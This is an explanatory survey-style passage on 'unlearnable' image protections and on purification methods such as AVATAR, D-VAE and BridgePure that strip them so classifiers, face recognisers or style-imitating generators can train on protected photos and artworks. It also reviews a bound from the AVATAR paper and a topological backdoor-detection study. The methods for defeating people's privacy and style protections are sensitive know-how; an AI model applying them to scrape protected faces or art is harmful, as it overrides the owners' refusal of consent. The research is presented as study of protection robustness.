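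Adversarial training was the main countermeasure before purification, but it tends to lower accuracy even on unprotected data. Fu and colleagues also designed REMN to withstand it. In experiments by Dolatabadi and colleagues, AVATAR outperformed adversarial training and overcame protections including REMN.

The two approaches also differ in how often their computation must be repeated. Adversarial training has to find new perturbations for every batch of pictures, which typically takes about ten extra passes through the network, and all of this must be repeated for every new classifier. AVATAR needs about 5 million evaluations of the diffusion model to purify the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures at $t^*=100$, but any number of classifiers can then use the result. Nie and colleagues describe diffusion purification as slow, which is a serious drawback for a classifier that has to answer immediately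 but matters much less to a company preparing a dataset once.

### Diffusion models trained on other pictures

If the diffusion model's training data include the clean originals of the protected pictures, the model might partly restore pictures it has memorized. A real scraper could not rely on this, because anyone who already had the originals would not need to scrape the protected copies. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore ran a test in which the diffusion model's training data did not overlap with the protected data. They also used diffusion models trained on other datasets, including ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, CIFAR-100, and only ten ImageNet classes.

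AVATAR still outperformed adversarial training when its diffusion model was trained on a different distribution of images, so it is unlikely to work mainly because the model memorized the original images. CIFAR-100 is an especially useful check because it shares no classes with CIFAR-10.

A likely explanation is that moderate noise leaves the main shapes in a picture intact, so the diffusion model only has to restore edges, textures and smooth areas, which look similar in most photographs. It would need to have learned much more about frogs or airplanes to rebuild them from heavy noise.

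A trainer who switches diffusion models may also have to change $t^*$. For the shrunken ImageNet pictures, Dolatabadi and colleagues used step 200 instead of 100. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, had found that the linear schedule adds noise too quickly for pictures this small, and proposed a slower one based on a cosine curve. On a cosine schedule of 1,000 steps, the noise at step 200 has a standard deviation of about 0.32, the same as at step 100 of the linear schedule, so the later step doesn't mean stronger purification.

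### Protected faces

The face-recognition test most closely resembles the case of someone who wants to keep selfies out of a recognition system. Dolatabadi and colleagues protected the pictures of 50 of the 10,572 people in a training set, so the system still had normal pictures of almost everyone. They purified the protected pictures with a diffusion model trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits.

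After purification, the system could again learn to recognise people protected with EMN, TAP or REMN. These methods would therefore give people little protection against a company that has a general model of faces, even if the company has no clean pictures of them.

SHR was the exception, as recognition did not recover. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues limit the overall size of its noise, whereas the other kinds have a limit on the change to each pixel value. Their limit for CIFAR-10 allows a typical change of 6 brightness steps, but if the noise altered only a quarter of the values, each of those could change by 12.

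SHR also consists of uniform patches, which random noise hides poorly because the noise averages out over each patch. In a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 shifts the average by only about 0.04, or roughly 6 brightness steps. Larger patches are even harder to hide. A diffusion model may therefore treat the patches as part of the picture and keep them. AVATAR overcame SHR on CIFAR-10, so patches alone don't guarantee protection, but larger photographs have room for larger patches.

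However, SHR left visible marks on the faces. The only method that survived purification in this test therefore failed the owner's other requirement, that the picture still look normal to friends.

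## Whether invisible protection can work

SHR survived purification in the face-recognition test, but only with noise that people could see. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that this trade-off is general. In their list of contributions, they write that achieving protection and usefulness together "is impossible", but later they say only that it "might not be possible".

One argument for the claim concerns timing. Dolatabadi and colleagues cite *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2022) for the point that once a photograph is shared, nobody can protect it against every later countermeasure. A company can store protected pictures and wait for a method that defeats the protection. This puts the owner at lasting risk, but it doesn't prove that every protection will eventually fail. The claim of impossibility depends on a second, mathematical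 argument.

### What the theorem proves

Theorem 1 in the AVATAR paper concerns a clean picture $x$ with $d$ pixel values and a protected copy $x+\delta$. AVATAR turns the protected copy into $\hat x$. If it purified the clean picture instead, the result would differ from $x$ by an average squared distance $\Delta$, which is the damage done by purification alone. Suppose that, for some positive constant $\mu$, the amount of added noise satisfies

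$$2\ln\frac{2\|\delta\|^2+4d}{\mu\Delta}\;\le\; t^*\beta_{t^*}\;\le\;\frac{\mu\Delta}{4d}$$

Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat x-x\|^2\;\le\;2(\mu+1)\Delta$$

The left-hand limit rises with the size of the perturbation $\delta$, so a larger perturbation requires more noise. The right-hand limit stops the noise from destroying the picture.

To prove this, Dolatabadi and colleagues imagine purifying the clean and protected copies side by side. After the forward step, the expected squared distance between the two noisy copies is at most $\|\delta\|^2+2d$. Each backward step pulls the copies closer together but also adds fresh noise to both. Adding up all the steps gives

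$$\big(\|\delta\|^2+2d\big)\,e^{-t^*\beta_{t^*}/2}+2d\,t^*\beta_{t^*}$$

The two conditions on the noise keep each of these terms below $\mu\Delta/2$. The purified copies are therefore close to each other, and the purified clean copy is within $\Delta$ of the original.

Dolatabadi and colleagues don't put numbers into the bound. Its left-hand limit can't exceed its right-hand one, which requires $\mu\Delta$ to be at least $2.81d$ even with no perturbation. The bound on the error is then above $5.6d$, or 5.6 per pixel value. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the squared difference between two of them is never more than 4, and even a purifier that turned an all-black picture completely white would satisfy the guarantee. At AVATAR's usual setting of $t^*=100$ on the linear schedule, the bound is weaker still, at about 7.2 per pixel value.

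The bound also hardly depends on the perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 image at the usual limit of 8/255, $2\|\delta\|^2$ is at most about 24, while $4d$ is 12,288. Doubling the limit raises the maximum of $2\|\delta\|^2$ to about 97, which barely changes the amount of noise required.

The proof also has a problem with the rate at which the copies approach each other. Dolatabadi and colleagues take this rate from earlier work by Chung, Sim and Ye and apply it to any two pictures. Multiplying the rates from step 100 down to step 2 gives about 0.001, so noisy pictures of a frog and a ship would come out almost identical, which doesn't happen in a working diffusion model. The assumption might hold for two pictures that start out very similar, but the proof would have to establish that.

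Even a tight version of the theorem would only give a sufficient condition for recovery, a range of noise levels at which AVATAR works. Proving that invisible protection is impossible would require showing that every invisible perturbation fails against some method. The theorem also measures a perturbation by its total size, which doesn't reliably predict whether people notice it. Slightly brightening a whole photograph can change the pixel values more than adding a faint grain that spoils it.

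The trainer's success, too, depends on whether the remaining noise still predicts the label, not on how close the pictures are to the originals. Dolatabadi and colleagues report how closely AVATAR reproduces clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and their figure corresponds to a squared error of roughly 0.02 per pixel value. The protective noise adds a squared error of at most 0.004. AVATAR therefore changes a picture more than the protection did, yet classifiers can learn from the result.

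The case against invisible protection therefore rests on experiments. In one, Dolatabadi and colleagues protected four CIFAR-10 classes with noise limits from 4/255 to 32/255. AVATAR recovered less accuracy as the noise grew, but the noise also became plainly visible. Their ImageNet-100 results support the case less strongly, because AVATAR raised accuracy on pictures protected with REMN only from 13% to 40%, compared with 80% for unprotected data.

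### Independent tests and stronger purifiers

Two later papers retested AVATAR on CIFAR-10 and introduced their own purifiers. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces D-VAE, which learns from the protected pictures alone, whereas AVATAR needs a diffusion model trained on clean pictures. D-VAE uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. Limiting how much information the code can carry removes much of the protective noise, along with some real detail.

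D-VAE estimates the protective noise from what is lost when it rebuilds a picture. A second decoder takes the code and one learned vector per class, and estimates the difference between the original input and the rebuilt picture. It can predict the noise fairly well because most of that noise follows a simple pattern within each class. D-VAE subtracts the prediction, repeats the procedure with a less restricted code, and then rebuilds the pictures once more.

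Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BridgePure*, instead assume a trainer who has a few unprotected pictures of the same kind and can run them through the protection tool, since such tools are often open to the public. These might be pictures the owner posted before using the tool, or photographs that other people took at a party. The trainer then uses the pairs of unprotected and protected pictures to train a model that reverses the protection. This "diffusion bridge" starts from the protected picture instead of from noise and refers back to it at every step, so it keeps more fine detail than AVATAR.

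The table gives the percent accuracy on clean test pictures after training on purified CIFAR-10 data. One-pixel noise changes a single pixel, often to its maximum value.

| Protection | AVATAR, tested by Yu, Wang and colleagues | AVATAR, tested by Wang and colleagues | D-VAE | BridgePure, 500 pairs | BridgePure, 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | 89.5 | 88.5 | 91.4 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| TAP | 89.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 92.9 |
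| REMN | 86.1 | 89.7 | 86.4 | 84.3 | 93.5 |
| SHR | 81.2 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| One-pixel | 71.6 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 |

Training on unprotected pictures gave 94.6% accuracy in the first paper and 94.0% in the second. AVATAR restored most of the lost accuracy in both tests. Their results on one-pixel noise differ by 16 points, probably because of different settings, and they also differ on whether AVATAR or D-VAE is better. Yu, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 84.7% for AVATAR and 90.0% for D-VAE over eight protections. In their test, AVATAR was only two points ahead of JPEG compression. Wang and colleagues ran both methods on nine protections, and AVATAR averaged 89.2% and D-VAE 87.9%.

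BridgePure came within about a point of normal accuracy on all nine protections with 4,000 pairs, and on seven with 500. These figures are close to the worst case for the owner, because Wang and colleagues report the best of four settings for each protection, and a real trainer might not know which to choose.

D-VAE and BridgePure also overcame protections that had held up against AVATAR. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training on REMN pictures purified with D-VAE gave 72.6% accuracy. On a face-recognition task with 100 people, BridgePure with 500 pairs restored accuracy on SHR-protected pictures to 87.8%, the same as without protection. The set-ups differ from those of Dolatabadi and colleagues, but neither protection looks likely to withstand purification in the long run.

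Larger perturbations did not reliably improve protection. Yu, Wang and colleagues doubled the limit on how much each pixel could change and made SHR four times as large. AVATAR's accuracy fell to 41.7% on SHR but stayed at 89.4% on TAP. D-VAE still averaged 87.6% over the five protections in this test. The structure of the noise therefore matters at least as much as its size, contrary to what the theorem suggests.

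D-VAE also helps a company that can't tell which of its pictures are protected. Yu, Wang and colleagues used its noise estimates to train a classifier that does well on protected pictures and badly on clean ones, then used the classifier to sort a mixed dataset. When a fifth of the pictures carried EMN or SHR noise, they found nearly all of them, although 29% to 53% of the pictures they flagged were clean. Accuracy after purifying the flagged pictures was between 90.6% and 93.5%, depending on the protection.

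### Protection designed to survive purification

Since diffusion models remove noise that looks unnatural, an owner could try to hide the shortcut in changes that look natural, such as a slight shift in lighting or colour. *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion autoencoder, which splits a picture into a code of 512 numbers for its general content and a second code for fine detail. DiffUE adjusts the content code until a stand-in classifier's loss is close to zero, as EMN does with pixels, then rebuilds the picture.

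Meerza and colleagues tested DiffUE on CIFAR-10 against LUE, a purifier based on a diffusion model. After purification, classifiers reached 34.0% accuracy on DiffUE pictures, compared with 90.3% on EMN and 89.6% on REMN. DiffUE kept accuracy below 20% under JPEG compression, grayscale conversion and adversarial training. In a survey of 56 photographers, digital artists and social media creators, participants rated 98.5% of DiffUE pictures as usable, the same share as for untouched pictures. They rated 56.5% of EMN pictures as usable.

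This is the best evidence against the claim of impossibility, but it has gaps. An accuracy of 34% is well above guessing, so the classifier still learned something from the purified pictures. Meerza and colleagues did not test AVATAR, D-VAE or BridgePure. AVATAR would probably not do much better than LUE, which was slightly stronger on eight of the nine protections that Wang and colleagues tested. BridgePure is a more serious threat, because it learns what a particular tool does to pictures and doesn't depend on the changes looking unnatural.

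The changes may also be larger than Meerza and colleagues intended. They chose settings to limit each pixel's change to 4 brightness steps, but the image quality they report for ImageNet corresponds to a typical change of nearly 6. Their figures for EMN and REMN also imply changes above those methods' limits, so other image processing may account for some of the difference.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, May 2026), published two months before DiffUE, reviews 187 works on unlearnable data and on machine unlearning, which removes information from models after training. It describes protective noise as often fragile under common training methods. A trainer can recover useful knowledge by purifying the pictures or by making small changes to a network already trained on them.

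Some researchers have tried to give owners a guarantee by proving an upper limit on the accuracy a trainer can reach. But such a limit applies only to a defined set of networks, and the owner can't force the trainer to use one of them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the certified limit may also be well below the accuracy a trainer can achieve. There is no general proof that invisible protection works or that it must fail.

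### Protection against image generators

Results for classifiers don't carry over directly to image generators. An artist may want to stop someone from imitating their style by fine-tuning a generator on a few of their paintings. Tools such as Glaze alter the paintings so that the generator's internal description of them resembles a different style. Of the more than 50 protection methods that Zhang and colleagues list, only seven are for image generation.

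Purification that removes fine detail may also leave images good enough to train a classifier but not to imitate a style. A classifier can learn to recognise frogs from slightly blurred pictures, but a style imitator needs to reproduce the brushstrokes.

Wang and colleagues tested BridgePure on this task with the consent of the artist Stanislav Voloshin. They protected 20 of his paintings with Glaze and with a similar tool called Mist, and assumed that the imitator also had 5 or 10 unprotected ones. A generator fine-tuned on the protected paintings produced pictures full of irregular patterns or blocks. Purifying the paintings before fine-tuning removed these marks. The evidence is weaker than for classifiers, since it comes from one artist and consists mainly of example pictures.

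### Tracing shortcuts inside a network

Purifiers try to remove a shortcut before training. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi and colleagues looked for signs of a shortcut in the trained network. They expected it to make groups of neurons respond together, and used a method that Zheng and colleagues had developed to detect backdoors.

The method runs pictures through the network and records how strongly each neuron responds to each picture. The distance between two neurons is one minus the correlation of their responses, so neurons that respond alike are close together. The method then connects each pair of neurons closer than a threshold, which it gradually raises. As the threshold rises, loops of connected neurons appear and later fill in. Persistent homology is the mathematics of tracking such shapes, and the persistence of a loop is the range of thresholds over which it exists.

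For example, four neurons could form a square in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.7 and opposite corners 0.5, so the distances are 0.3 and 0.5. A loop appears when the threshold reaches 0.3. At 0.5 the opposite corners connect and fill the square with triangles, so the loop's persistence is 0.2.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on each of six unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 and another 70 on clean data. Average persistence was higher for all six unlearnable versions, and the differences were statistically significant. They took this as a sign that the networks rely too confidently on the shortcut. But when they repeated the experiment with DenseNet-121, a different kind of network, average persistence was lower than for clean data in four of the six. The ranges also overlap. On ResNet-18, clean networks averaged 0.022 (standard deviation 0.005) and those trained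 on TAP averaged 0.028 (standard deviation 0.006), so a single measurement would often not be enough to tell them apart.

Comparing the whole pattern of loops gave more consistent results. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured how far each network's pattern was from a clean network's. They also retrained only the last layer of each network on a small set of clean pictures, a test known as a linear probe, to see how much useful information the network's features still held. The table includes two protections not discussed so far, neural tangent generalization attacks (NTGA) and autoregressive noise (AR).

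| Training data | ResNet-18: distance | ResNet-18: probe accuracy | DenseNet-121: distance | DenseNet-121: probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.44 | 86.5% | 1.98 | 94.9% |
| TAP | 0.61 | 58.0% | 2.16 | 72.1% |
| SHR | 0.92 | 42.8% | 3.11 | 50.3% |
| NTGA | 0.97 | 31.0% | 3.11 | 51.9% |
| EMN | 1.02 | 33.1% | 2.61 | 54.3% |
| REMN | 1.10 | 35.8% | 4.69 | 43.3% |
| AR | 1.31 | 27.6% | 4.75 | 32.6% |

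Networks further from the clean ones generally held less useful information, although the order is not perfect for ResNet-18 and the comparison covers only six protections. The probe results also suggest that networks can learn useful information from "unlearnable" data. A ResNet-18 trained on TAP classified only 17.7% of clean test pictures correctly, but retraining its last layer raised this to 58.0%.

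Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that owners could design stronger protection by making this distance as large as possible. That might leave fewer useful features in the network, but it wouldn't necessarily help against purification. AR had the largest distance on both networks, yet AVATAR recovered more accuracy from it on CIFAR-10 than from any other protection, at 91.6%. SHR was much closer to the clean networks, and AVATAR was least effective against it.

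An appendix extends the study to eight backdoor attacks, again with 70 networks each. Dolatabadi and colleagues averaged the persistence of the five most persistent loops in each network. The average was 0.099 for clean networks, 0.176 for BadNets and 0.195 for the label-consistent attack, but only 0.108 for WaNet, well within the normal spread. In the other main test case, they compared ordinary face classifiers with ones trained to reduce gender bias. The ordinary classifiers had more persistent loops for all ten attributes tested, such as blonde hair, though the difference was small for some.

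This diagnosis is most useful for backdoors, since ordinary testing already exposes a network trained on unlearnable examples. The method does not remove the shortcut in either case. Dolatabadi and colleagues propose penalising suspicious loops during training, but acknowledge that existing tools are too slow to do this for large networks.
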